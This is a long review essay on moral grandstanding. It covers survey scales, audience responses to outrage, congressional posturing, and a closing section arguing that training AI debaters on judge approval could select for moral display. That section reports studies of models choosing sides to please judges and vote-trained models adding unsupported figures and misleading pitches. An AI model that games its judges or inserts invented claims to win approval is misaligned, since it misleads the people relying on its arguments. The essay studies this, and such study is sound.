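Left-wing and right-wing people had similar scores in most of the 2019 studies. In Study 4, for example, Democrats averaged 4.69 on prestige strivings and Republicans 4.81, while Democrats scored slightly higher on dominance strivings. However, people at either end of the political spectrum had higher prestige scores than moderates.

Grubbs and colleagues examined this second pattern more closely in 981 students and the 1,063 adults from Study 3. Participants rated how well the words "conservative", "traditional", "liberal" and "progressive" described them, each from 0 to 6, and the gap between the first two ratings and the last two measured how extreme their views were. Someone who answers 5 for the first two and 1 for the last two has a gap of 4, as does someone with the reverse answers. Participants did this for their views in general and for four areas, such as fiscal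 and foreign policy. Prestige strivings correlated with these gaps at about 0.2 among the students and about 0.1 among the adults.

The researchers also measured affective polarization in the 2,519 adults from Study 6. This is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 and said how they would feel if their child married one of its supporters. Stronger prestige strivings were associated with larger differences on both questions and with more extreme views, even when the researchers controlled for narcissism and political interest.

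These links are consistent but weak, with correlations of around 0.13 in this last sample. If scores followed a bell curve, a person with above-average prestige strivings would have about a 54% chance of above-average extremism, compared with 50% for a person picked at random.

The researchers expected people with high dominance strivings to be especially hostile to the other party. Most of the simple correlations were slightly negative, and the article is inconsistent about whether any link remained after controlling for other traits. The results section reports a positive link with one measure of hostility, the question about a child's marriage, but according to the discussion there was no significant link. Grubbs and colleagues suggest that a person who wants to humiliate opponents can call them names without changing her own views, whereas a person who wants her allies' admiration has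 to seem more committed than those allies. This explanation fits Tosi and Warmke's account of ramping up.

Extreme views could equally come before grandstanding, since people who hold them may be keener to spread them. Grubbs and colleagues consider this plausible but less likely, because models in which extremism predicted grandstanding fitted the data worse. In the first two samples the difference was tiny. For the students, the fit index was 0.971 instead of 0.975. Participants also answered all the questions at one time, so no model could show which came first. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and it is not an independent confirmation because its data came from the same project as the 2019 article.

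In other work by the same group, people with high prestige scores voted, volunteered and gave to charity more, while people with high dominance scores were less likely to vote. An engaged citizen with strong opinions would have the same profile as the prestige grandstander, which is again a reason to wonder what the six statements measure.

### Age and gender

Most of this research came from one group in one country. Petrova (2026), in *Young men use moral outrage to claim status in political debates*, describes a larger study by Sebastian Jungkunz in the journal *Political Psychology*. Jungkunz gave the scale to 8,420 adults aged 18 to 69 in Germany, France, Greece and Hungary, which have quite different political histories.

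Men aged 18 to 35 had the highest dominance scores, whichever party they supported. A typical 18-year-old man scored a point higher than a woman of the same age, which is a big difference given that the standard deviation in the American samples was about 1.4 points. The gap narrowed with age and had almost vanished among the oldest respondents. Prestige strivings hardly varied with age, gender or party, although Jungkunz had expected women to score higher.

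As in the United States, both scores had little to do with which party someone supported and more to do with how extreme their views were. These results make it less likely that the American findings are specific to a two-party system.

Jungkunz argues that people treat masculinity as a status that men have to keep proving and can easily lose, so some young men prove it by crushing opponents in arguments, but the survey didn't test this. Young men might be more willing than young women to admit that they like shaming people. Comparing people of different ages doesn't show whether men grow out of it or whether today's young men differ from earlier generations. Jungkunz also points out that online panels may include too many people who spend a lot of time on the internet, where antagonism gets attention.

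### What the prestige statements leave out

None of the six prestige statements is about wanting to be admired. Three are about inspiring others or getting them to share the respondent's beliefs. In the other three, the respondent says she is good at sharing her beliefs, that she wants to be on the right side of history, and that it is important to share her views even if this helps nobody.

A doctor who campaigns for vaccination might score high on the scale even if she would happily campaign anonymously. She hopes others will come to share her beliefs, thinks those beliefs should inspire people, and wants to be on the right side of history. But she isn't grandstanding by Tosi and Warmke's own test, because she wouldn't be disappointed to learn that her listeners had vaccinated their children and thought no better of her. The scale could have included a statement about that disappointment.

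*Structuring hierarchy concepts* (Körner, Overbeck and Schütz, 2025) reviewed 67 scales of power, status, dominance and prestige, and found that researchers often use one of these words for a scale that measures something else. It defines status as the respect and esteem others have for a person, and influence as the ability to change what others think, feel or do. By these definitions, at least half of the prestige statements are about wanting influence. Influence can bring respect, and many people want both, but the doctor wants only influence.

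The statement about the right side of history comes closest to Tosi and Warmke's idea of wanting to seem respectable, although it mentions being right rather than being seen to be right. It also fits least well with the other five prestige statements. Its loading, a measure of how closely a statement is related to what the group has in common, was 0.52 in Study 4 and 0.45 in Study 5, while the others had loadings of about 0.7 to 0.8.

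The statements may also measure a belief that one's own views are better than other people's. The 2019 researchers acknowledge that this belief resembles grandstanding and say they did not measure it. Comparing the two would be useful, because earlier work had found that people with extreme views are especially likely to hold this belief. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, in *Are You a Moral Grandstander?*, would also like research to distinguish grandstanding from moral righteousness.

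The dominance statements are more direct about motive. One is about sharing beliefs to show opponents that the respondent is better than them, which is very close to the recognition desire. The other three are about making opponents feel bad or ashamed. Someone might want that out of spite, or because she thinks racists ought to be ashamed, without hoping anyone will think well of her.

### Whether people can report the motive

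Survey answers about this motive are hard to trust if, as Tosi and Warmke think, grandstanders hide it and some don't know they have it. Anonymity makes the motive easier to admit, but only for people who are aware of it. A man who posts about every injustice for praise may sincerely deny that he does it to look better than others.

The scale probably overstates the prestige motive and understates the dominance motive. Someone who wants to look good may agree too readily with the prestige statements, which sound flattering, and would deny the dominance statements, which sound unpleasant. People with antagonistic personalities may care less about how they sound. If so, they would score higher on dominance than others with the same motive, which could explain part of the strong correlation between antagonism and dominance scores.

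The respondents also reported the outcomes. A quarrelsome person may remember a dinner as a fight about immigration, while a peaceable guest at the same dinner remembers a lively evening. People who like to think of themselves as fighters for justice may overstate both their wish to shame opponents and the number of conflicts they have had. This could inflate the link between the scale and conflict without any grandstanding. Reports from friends would help measure the conflicts, and the 2019 researchers recommend using several informants. Such reports would help less with the motive, because Flowerree and Satta give reasons to doubt that observers can identify it.

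The scores are still somewhat informative despite these problems. People's answers were fairly stable over a month, with correlations of 0.70 for prestige strivings and 0.66 for dominance strivings, and the two-part pattern reappeared in every sample. The dominance scores are better evidence of the motive to grandstand than the prestige scores. It is hard to see how admitting to speaking up to shame people would make someone look good, so the main worry is that many people with this motive will deny it. High prestige scores show that people care about spreading their moral views, but they are only weak evidence that people want credit for doing so.

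### From answers to actual speech

Even a perfect measure of the trait wouldn't identify grandstanding in a conversation, because grandstanding is something a person does on a particular occasion. Someone with a strong wish for admiration may report a crime only because he wants the police to come. Someone who rarely thinks about her reputation may still give one speech to win applause.

Study 6 came nearest to measuring behaviour. Participants answered questions about eight things they might do on social media, such as sharing a post they disagreed with to make fun of it. People with higher scores on either part said they had done such things more recently. After a week, those with higher dominance scores also reported doing them slightly more often than their earlier habits would predict. But one of the eight was sharing something "to make yourself look good", which measures the motive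 again. If the same people admit to the motive on both questionnaires, this mainly shows that they answer consistently.

Researchers would learn more by comparing the scores with what people had written, as the 2019 article recommends. If people who demanded harsher punishments than the previous speakers scored higher than those who didn't, that would support Tosi and Warmke's list of forms. If they scored no higher, Westra would have good reason to say that they might just be angry. None of these surveys examined people's posts, so his objection remains unanswered.

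## Do audiences reward moral display?

A speaker who wants moral recognition gains from grandstanding only if audiences give her that recognition. Tosi and Warmke assume that they generally do, and their argument about free riding depends on this assumption. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people respond to punishment, outrage and political posturing, but they seldom know the speaker's motive, so most of their findings concern moral display rather than grandstanding. They have also measured different responses, including whether people trust a speaker, notice her, like her, vote for her or come to agree with her. A speaker can get one of these responses without the others, as when an angry post spreads widely among people who think poorly of its author.

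### Trusting people who punish and condemn

In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) ask why people make sacrifices to punish wrongdoers who have not harmed them. They propose that punishers earn a reputation for trustworthiness. Punishment can signal this only if trustworthy people lose less by punishing, on balance, than untrustworthy people do, perhaps because the victims they defend return the favor or because they have more friends to protect them from retaliation.

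Suppose half of all strangers are trustworthy. You gain 1 from dealing with a trustworthy stranger and lose 2 from dealing with an exploitative one, so you lose 0.5 on average if you deal with a random stranger, and you should stay away. Now suppose that 40% of trustworthy strangers punish a cheat when they can, compared with 10% of exploitative ones. The probability that a punisher is trustworthy is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, so you gain 0.4 on average from dealing with one.

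A better signal can cancel this advantage. Suppose strangers can also help someone at their own expense, and 80% of the trustworthy ones do so but only 10% of the others. If punishing and helping are otherwise unrelated, the probability that someone who punishes but doesn't help is trustworthy is

(0.4 × 0.2)/(0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 47%.

At 47% you would lose by dealing with her, so you should ignore the punishment and look for helpers.

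Jordan and colleagues tested this online with 1,199 pairs of people, a signaller and a chooser. The signaller first played a game with other people where one player could share money with another, and a bystander could pay to punish a selfish player. Some signallers could share, some could punish, and some played both roles in turn. The chooser learned what the signaller had done and decided how much money to send her. The researchers tripled this money, and the signaller decided how much to return. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between signallers who punished or shared and those who had the chance but didn't.

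| What the signaller could do | Extra sent to punishers | Extra returned by punishers | Extra sent to helpers | Extra returned by helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only | 16 | 8 | – | – |
| Help only | – | – | 39 | 25 |
| Both | 4 | −0.3 | 37 | 22 |

When Choosers could not see whether someone had been generous, they trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more. Once Choosers could see this, punishing earned a person little trust and did not predict how much she would return. Signallers seemed to anticipate this, since 41% punished when they could not also help, compared with 30% when they could.

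Other experiments found that people prefer helpers. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82% of participants preferred bystanders who compensated the victim. They also disliked bystanders who let an offence pass. Only 45% preferred someone who had accepted an unfair offer on another person's behalf, compared with 73% for victims who accepted one themselves. People apparently want bystanders to react, preferably by helping.

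*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* examined whether people spend more on punishing when they are competing to be trusted as a partner, much as Tosi and Warmke expect speakers to make stronger moral claims. People spent more on punishing when someone was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and they were less inclined to use punishment than help to attract a partner. This is some evidence against a general moral arms race, although punishing more in this game cost money, which is not usually true of making a stronger moral claim.

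People can also earn trust through words alone, by condemning misconduct. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a study in which 619 people read four stories about misconduct, such as a student cheating on a take-home exam. In some versions the character they later rated condemned the misconduct, and in others somebody else did. Some versions also revealed how the character herself behaved. Condemning the misconduct made her seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only to readers who didn't know how she behaved. As in the punishment game, moral display mattered most to people who knew little else about the person, as is usual on social media.

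Audiences may not be wary of a display that benefits the person making it, though signalling theory predicts that they should be. In the experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, people cooperated less when bystanders made money by punishing. Yet those who stood to gain from cooperation disproportionately chose games with paid punishers, and gave up nearly 20% of their expected earnings by doing so. Most participants assumed that paying punishers would lead to more punishment, and that more punishment would lead to more cooperation. They were therefore choosing protection as much as judging character, but the experiments still suggest that people can reward punishers who have an obvious selfish motive.

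### Whether moral words attract attention

In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues reported that moral emotion, including outrage, helps messages spread. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion", in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional such word went with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion.

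Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result with the original data. They also tried the method on six other collections of tweets, about subjects including Brexit and the #MeToo movement, and found the effect in only two, on COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. When they added the original study's controls, such as how many followers the tweet's author had, the effect disappeared for COVID-19.

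They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, called XYZ contagion, by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words did. Longer tweets contain more of every letter and may spread further for some other reason, such as having more content. The number of moral words could likewise predict retweets only because it is correlated with something else that makes tweets spread.

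Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, answered with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages and a meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories. On average, a message was 12% more likely to be shared for each additional moral-emotional word (confidence interval 6% to 19%). If the effect multiplies with each word, as in the statistical model, three such words would increase sharing by about 40%.

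The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure moral language. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed nine collections of tweets from both sides of the dispute, using an AI language model to judge whether each tweet had moral content. Moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of the nine. For COVID-19, the expected number of retweets was 3.35 times as high when the model identified moral content, but 1.15 times as high when a word list was used. The model agreed with human coders only 72% of the time, slightly more than the word lists did (68% to 70%). Greater accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, and the two methods may measure different things. The work is still in progress.

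The replication makes it hard to dismiss moral contagion as a quirk of the first three topics. The objection about causes remains, because the same hidden factor may produce the correlation in all 27 studies.

Sharing a message is also different from acting on it. In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) examined almost 1.3 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Petitions whose posts expressed one standard deviation more outrage received about 7% more likes and 10% more reposts, but no more signatures. Kind and caring language went with about 16% more signatures, but no clear difference in likes or reposts. Language about taking action and words such as "we" and "us" also went with more signatures.

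Outrage may still have helped a little by bringing petitions to more people. Among petitions that spread equally widely, those with more outrage received fewer signatures. That could mean outrage puts readers off, or that people use it for causes that are harder to win. Either way, judging posts by their likes would mislead a campaigner about which ones win signatures.

### Learning from likes

People seem to learn from likes. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used 26,000 labelled tweets to train a program to recognise outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

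If a user's outraged tweets got twice their usual number of likes and shares one day, she expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day she tweeted. This increase is small, though politicians and others with large followings can get far more than double their usual feedback. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, possibly because they had already learned what their followers liked. It was also weaker or absent for negative language overall, so users weren't simply becoming more negative.

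Two experiments, each with 120 participants, tested whether likes cause the change. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network, then chose in each of 30 rounds whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. The researchers asked them to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average. Participants who had seen mostly outraged tweets chose outrage in the first round by odds of about five to one. Those who had seen only neutral tweets at first preferred neutral ones but moved towards outrage as they received likes.

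The experiments show that likes can teach people to post outrage, but not that real audiences prefer it, because the researchers decided which tweets would earn more likes. They also told participants to seek likes. The first-round choices matter as much as the learning, because people who had seen an outraged feed copied it before receiving any reward, much like the newcomer Tosi and Warmke describe. A few people who respond to likes could therefore change the way many others write.

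### Grandstanding in Congress

Politicians seek votes, which are worth more to them than likes. At a 2021 hearing on the response to Hurricane Ida, Representative Ralph Norman used his time with a disaster official to complain about the border, inflation and Afghanistan. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, Park (2023) asked whether voters reward this sort of speech, using about a million statements from 12,821 hearings of the US House of Representatives between 1997 and 2016.

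To measure grandstanding, Park first had online workers compare paragraphs from the hearings. Of 387 people who tried out, 169 passed a test and got the job. They saw two paragraphs at a time and picked the one that sounded more like grandstanding. With 3,000 paragraphs and 30,000 comparisons, each paragraph came up 20 times. Park turned these choices into scores with a standard model, in which the probability that a worker picks paragraph j over paragraph i is

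exp(b(aⱼ − aᵢ))/(1 + exp(b(aⱼ − aᵢ))).

Here a is how strongly a paragraph grandstands and b is how reliable the worker is. If b is 1 and one paragraph is 1 point stronger than the other, the worker picks the stronger one 73% of the time. Park then trained text-analysis programs on 2,700 of the scored paragraphs and used the programs to score every statement from 0 to 100. On the 300 paragraphs left out of the training, the programs' scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the human scores.

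The workers counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a policy position on subjective grounds, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. This definition is broader than moral grandstanding. For example, a member who says she opposes a dam because her district dislikes it is taking a subjective position without displaying her morals. The workers judged only the words, so the score doesn't measure a member's motive. Park's score is best understood as a measure of political posturing, much of which is moral display.

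Park compared each member's terms with one another, so lasting differences between members, such as charm, can't explain the result. When a member's average score was 1 point higher, her share of the vote at the next election was about 0.07 percentage points higher (standard error 0.031), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.13. Park considers even this one-point effect large for a campaign, equivalent to broadcasting almost three more television advertisements. But most members' scores changed by no more than 4.34 points between terms. A change of 4.34 points would correspond to about 0.3 percentage points of the vote, which would decide only a very close race.

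A member's score did not predict her vote share at the previous election, so popularity doesn't seem to have come first. Park still calls the finding correlational, since something else may have changed in the same term. For example, a member might hire better staff who write sharper speeches and run a better campaign.

Voters responded to grandstanding but gave members no credit for being effective legislators. Political action committees, which donate on behalf of organised interests, gave more to effective legislators and didn't respond to grandstanding. These donors presumably follow legislators' work more closely than most voters do. Grandstanding statements were associated with more votes when many members attended the hearing and fewer when attendance was poor, perhaps because only specialists were paying attention to the poorly attended hearings. In a separate survey analysis, the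 gains came mainly from people who had not supported the member before, rather than from higher turnout among existing supporters.

Personal attacks are a narrower kind of posturing. In *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026) used an AI model to find them in 2.2 million statements by members of the 2023–2025 US Congress. They counted attacks on someone's character, honesty or patriotism, but not criticism of policies. The 25 members who attacked most got more cable news coverage than the 75 who attacked least combined. On X, posts with personal attacks averaged 606 reposts, compared with 244 for posts that criticised policies.

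Yet members who insulted people more raised no more money, and after the researchers allowed for how safe their districts were, they had no larger majorities. The result on majorities is weak evidence against Park, because the majorities come from the November 2022 elections, before the members made these statements. Insulting people is also different from posturing at a hearing. The evidence on attention and money is sounder, and suggests that a politician can become much more visible by attacking people without attracting more donations.

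### When moral display backfires

An angry reply that would look brave on its own can look cruel when it is one of many. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral* describes six studies by Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, with more than 3,300 participants. Participants saw an offensive post with angry replies and were asked what they thought of one of the people who had replied. They thought worse of that person when many others had replied too, although her words were the same. In that case they also felt sorrier for the offender and saw the replies as bullying.

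Sympathy for the offender doesn't fully explain this. According to Stanford News (2018), participants felt less sympathy when the offender was a white supremacist, but thought just as badly of someone who joined in. These results suggest that piling on is a poor way to look good, at least to onlookers. Someone who joins after many others adds little to the case against the offender and shares the blame for their criticism. Her friends may still admire her, but the studies didn't test that.

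People who gain trust by condemning others' behavior lose it when they are found to behave the same way. In the third study in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music if she had condemned downloading than if she had simply denied doing it. But they judged hypocrites who admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. Admitting to an unrelated offence didn't help, so participants were not just rewarding honesty or humility. They apparently resented hypocrites for implying that they behaved well, and forgave those who took it back.

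People can also resent someone who really does behave well. Julia Minson and Monin called this do-gooder derogation in a 2012 study of what meat eaters think of vegetarians. When asked what words they associated with vegetarians, 47% of participants gave negative ones. Participants gave more negative words if they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, and in a second study they rated vegetarians lower after imagining how vegetarians would judge them. In a 2008 study by Monin and other colleagues, people who had gone along with a racist task disliked someone who refused to do it, but observers who had not taken part did not. Moral display therefore seems riskiest before an audience that has done what the speaker condemns.

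Another risk is that people tend to think less of a good deed done in public than of the same deed done in private, because the public one might be for show. Psychologists call this virtue discounting. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025), in *People Are More Skeptical of Others' Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, investigated why people display their virtue anyway. An earlier version of the article reports that participants discounted other people's public virtue but expected others to see their own as more principled. They also expected observers to discount a third person more than themselves. This difference disappeared when participants compared themselves directly with others.

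Penalties for moral display may do little to discourage it if people think they are exceptions. A man who rolls his eyes at his colleagues' posts about charity can still expect his own posts to look sincere.

Observers misjudge feelings as well as motives. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* compared how outraged Twitter users said they were soon after posting with how outraged other people judged them to be from the posts. The observers systematically saw more outrage than the users reported. People who agree with a mildly annoyed user may therefore credit her with deep conviction, while people who disagree may think she is more hostile than she is.

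### Judging the speaker and judging the claim

Whether an audience rewards moral display depends a good deal on whether it is on the speaker's side. *More biased = more trustworthy* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people read politically slanted descriptions of events. Slanted wording made the speaker seem more trustworthy to people who shared her politics and less trustworthy to those who did not. It also made opponents more likely to disagree with her about the event. Park's finding about previous non-supporters is a partial exception, though someone who didn't vote for a member last time isn't necessarily an opponent.

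*The Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Grandstanding*, one of the few studies to address grandstanding directly, found that people see prestige-based grandstanding more favourably than the dominance-based kind. A cleaner test would show observers the same claim with and without moral display, and measure separately how much they admire the speaker and how much they agree with her.

Participants could dislike someone for joining a crowd of critics without deciding that the original post was acceptable. In a follow-up that Sawaoka discusses in SPSP's *Can Online Viral Outrage Change Hearts and Minds*, he and Monin asked whether outrage convinces people that the offender deserves blame. As more people expressed outrage, observers became more outraged themselves but also more sympathetic to the offender. Their outrage increased blame and their sympathy reduced it, so the two effects partly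 cancelled out.

The trust experiments show that condemning a cheat can improve someone's reputation, but they didn't test whether it makes her argument more convincing. Someone choosing a business partner needs to know about the other person's character, and condemnation is at least weak evidence of it. But a speaker's disgust at landlords is almost no evidence of whether rent control reduces the supply of housing. A listener might accept the argument because the disgust makes her trust the speaker more, or she might admire the speaker and still want to see the figures.

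## The case that judge approval would produce grandstanding in AI debaters

Trainers who reward an AI debater for every verdict in its favour don't specify how it should win. If judges lean towards the side that sounds more morally serious, the debater will probably learn to sound that way, much as Twitter users post more outrage after their outraged tweets get likes.

### Grandstanding without a wish for recognition

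This prediction is about grandstanding-like behaviour, meaning output with the typical forms of grandstanding, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI system can want anything. Tosi and Warmke say that even a newcomer who copies grandstanders in good faith can be grandstanding, "though perhaps of a nonparadigmatic sort". An AI debater is a little like the newcomer, because it learned to write from human texts and some of the people who wrote them were grandstanding. But the newcomer believes that people ought to talk this way, and a debater could pick up the habit without that belief.

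Language models already produce moral talk that doesn't match their conduct. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. It calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap" and suggests that training may reward models for expressing kind values but not for acting on them. It also offers the more mundane explanation that models tend to agree with flattering descriptions of themselves.

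*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted the moral explanations of 13 models by stages of moral development, the highest of which appeal to general principles. All 13 models gave mostly high-stage explanations, far more often than people do, and some gave them even for choices typical of a low stage. The paper suggests calling this "moral ventriloquism". Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on approval, but a system can evidently produce high-minded language without the matching motive.

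A human grandstander, such as a politician, may also be content if the audience rejects her proposal but admires her for making it, whereas a debater gets nothing for impressing the judge if it loses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, told debaters to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, and reminded them that "winning the game is the primary objective".

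Moral display therefore helps a debater only if the judge infers something from it that bears on the verdict. Suppose that in the debate over the hospital's last ventilator, the debater arguing for the older patient says it is appalled that anyone would put a price on a grandmother's life. The judge might take the outrage as a sign that the other side has missed something serious, or might see this debater as more principled and so believe its figures on how long each patient is likely to survive. If the judge draws neither inference, the remark has wasted some of the debater's word limit.

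Some evidence suggests that emotion could sway AI judges. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. That emotion was in the scenario rather than in an advocate's speech, but a judge that responds to irrelevant distress in the facts may well respond to it in an argument.

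### How selection could spread moral display

Moral display will become more common in a debater's arguments if some of them contain it and others don't, the ones that do win more often, and training makes the debater produce more arguments like the winning ones. Natural selection spreads useful traits in the same way, and nobody has to intend the result.

Suppose that 10% of arguments contain moral display, and that these win 55% of their contests against arguments without it. Two arguments of the same kind are equally likely to win. In each round, the trainer pairs the arguments at random, discards the losers and makes a second copy of each winner. If p is the share of arguments with display, the share in the next round is

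p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.55 = p + 0.1p(1 − p).

The p² covers the pairs in which both arguments contain display, so the winner always contains it. The other term on the left covers the mixed pairs, of which display wins 55%. The first round raises the share only slightly, from 10% to 10.9%, but the odds of display, p/(1 − p), grow by 10% to 11% in every round. For the share to go from 10% to 90%, the odds have to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes about 44 rounds.

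| Contests that display wins against arguments without it | Rounds for display to go from 10% to 90% of arguments |
|---|---|
| 50% | never |
| 51% | about 220 |
| 52% | about 110 |
| 55% | about 44 |
| 60% | about 22 |

So the judge doesn't have to be gullible, because a preference that changes one verdict in a hundred is enough if training goes on long enough and nothing else changes. The example is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its speed, because its rounds don't correspond to steps of real training, which adjusts a model's probabilities instead of copying texts and could be much faster or slower.

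The argument fails if there is no moral display to select. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with AI models, found that the models rely mostly on logic, structured reasoning and evidence, and less on emotional or social appeals. So moral display may be rare at the start. That would delay its spread, but less than one might expect. In the example, moral display takes about 25 extra rounds to grow from 1% to 10%.

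Debaters can also adapt to a judge before any training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. They then described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to defend. In one case, a model that put duty before retribution was told its judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour. They were more persuasive when they defended their own earlier views, and the AI that actually judged the debates was instructed to be objective, so this wasn't obviously a good strategy. But a model that will change sides to suit a judge will presumably also change its tone.

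Moral display might spread even if it did nothing to persuade the judge. Trainers usually reinforce a whole argument, so if the drafts that express outrage also happen to contain better reasons, training will reinforce both.

In the example, an argument either has display or lacks it, so display stops being an advantage once every argument has it. Real display comes in degrees, so when both debaters sound concerned, one may gain an advantage by sounding appalled.

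### A model that judged its own moral arguments

An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closest to testing the selection argument on moral questions. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to write moral arguments that a judge would prefer. They hoped that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well.

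They took 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model had to resolve every dilemma from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's, which made 780 tasks. It wrote eight answers to each task and then judged them itself, comparing every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Answers that did better in these comparisons earned a higher reward, minus a penalty for length.

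The judging instructions listed 15 qualities of a good argument. Most concerned things like whether the premises support the conclusion, but the list also asked whether the argument makes its author worthy of belief and whether it appeals successfully to emotion. A judge who follows these instructions has a direct reason to reward some kinds of moral display. But the list also asked whether the tone was proportionate to the issue, which should count against needless outrage.

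The untrained model was a reasonable judge. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it gave a consistent preference about two-thirds of the time, and 78.5% of those preferences matched the human ratings. A much larger model matched the ratings 80.4% of the time.

The model went through all the tasks twice, and its use of words of obligation such as "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations from the first pass to the second. Of the wording features that changed consistently, these words were also rewarded most, with a gain of 0.12 for each standard deviation. But the answers also grew from about 780 to 1,078 words over the training, and adjusting for length reduces the rise in obligation words to 0.26 standard deviations.

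The model's style of reasoning also changed, with fewer uses of "because" and "though" and more of "thus". In a first-pass answer about an execution, it wrote that a human being has worth because she is a rational agent. On the second pass, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". Most of these changes went in the same direction under all five ethical theories. Words of obligation also rose about as much in a separate run on invented dilemmas (1.02 standard deviations), so the novels probably didn't cause the rise.

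The trained model was more decisive on other tests, but its moral judgment was no better.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice on a personal problem is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
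| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model scored its own replies for two faults, indirectness and framing. When a larger model rescored the replies, the rates were different, but both sets of scores showed that indirectness had fallen and framing had risen.

These results support part of the selection argument. A judge's preferences changed how a model talked about morality, mostly in the direction the judge rewarded, and the model became more emphatic but not wiser. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't measure self-praise or outrage, and words of obligation aren't moral display. A listener learns nothing about the speaker's virtue from "The council should fund the shelter." The task also required a clear recommendation about what should be done, so the model may partly have been learning to follow its instructions.

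Two other findings suggest that the change wasn't a move towards grandstanding. Words of possibility such as "may" and "might" also became more common, so the model wasn't simply growing more certain. And in the model's own answers, the reward correlated least with the judge's separate verdict on rhetoric, at 0.53, compared with 0.68 for logic and 0.94 for how well the argument helped to settle the issue and dealt with objections. The rhetoric verdict included credibility and emotional appeal, so the qualities closest to moral display seem to have mattered less than the others.

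The experiment also had no opposing debater. All eight answers to a task argued from the same ethical theory, and none replied to another. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, although the two variants they tried showed nearly the same rise in words of obligation.

### Models that compete for votes

Voters choose a person as well as a policy, so a candidate gains more directly from looking good than a debater does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for a simulated audience's votes, purchases and likes by writing campaign speeches, sales pitches and social media posts.

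A model read a real candidate's biography and wrote two campaign speeches. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. The researchers gave every voter a short life story, at least one of which was that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They then trained the model only on the speeches that most voters preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the voters said about the speeches. In both methods, the researchers told the model to stay faithful to the biography.

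The trained models' speeches beat those of the untrained models in 52.4% to 54.9% of contests. The range was 52.4% to 57.5% for posts and 50.1% to 56.3% for sales pitches. El and Zou then used another AI model, GPT-4o, to look for undesirable content. The table shows how often it found some.

| Content | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
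| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Figures in speeches that the source lacked | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
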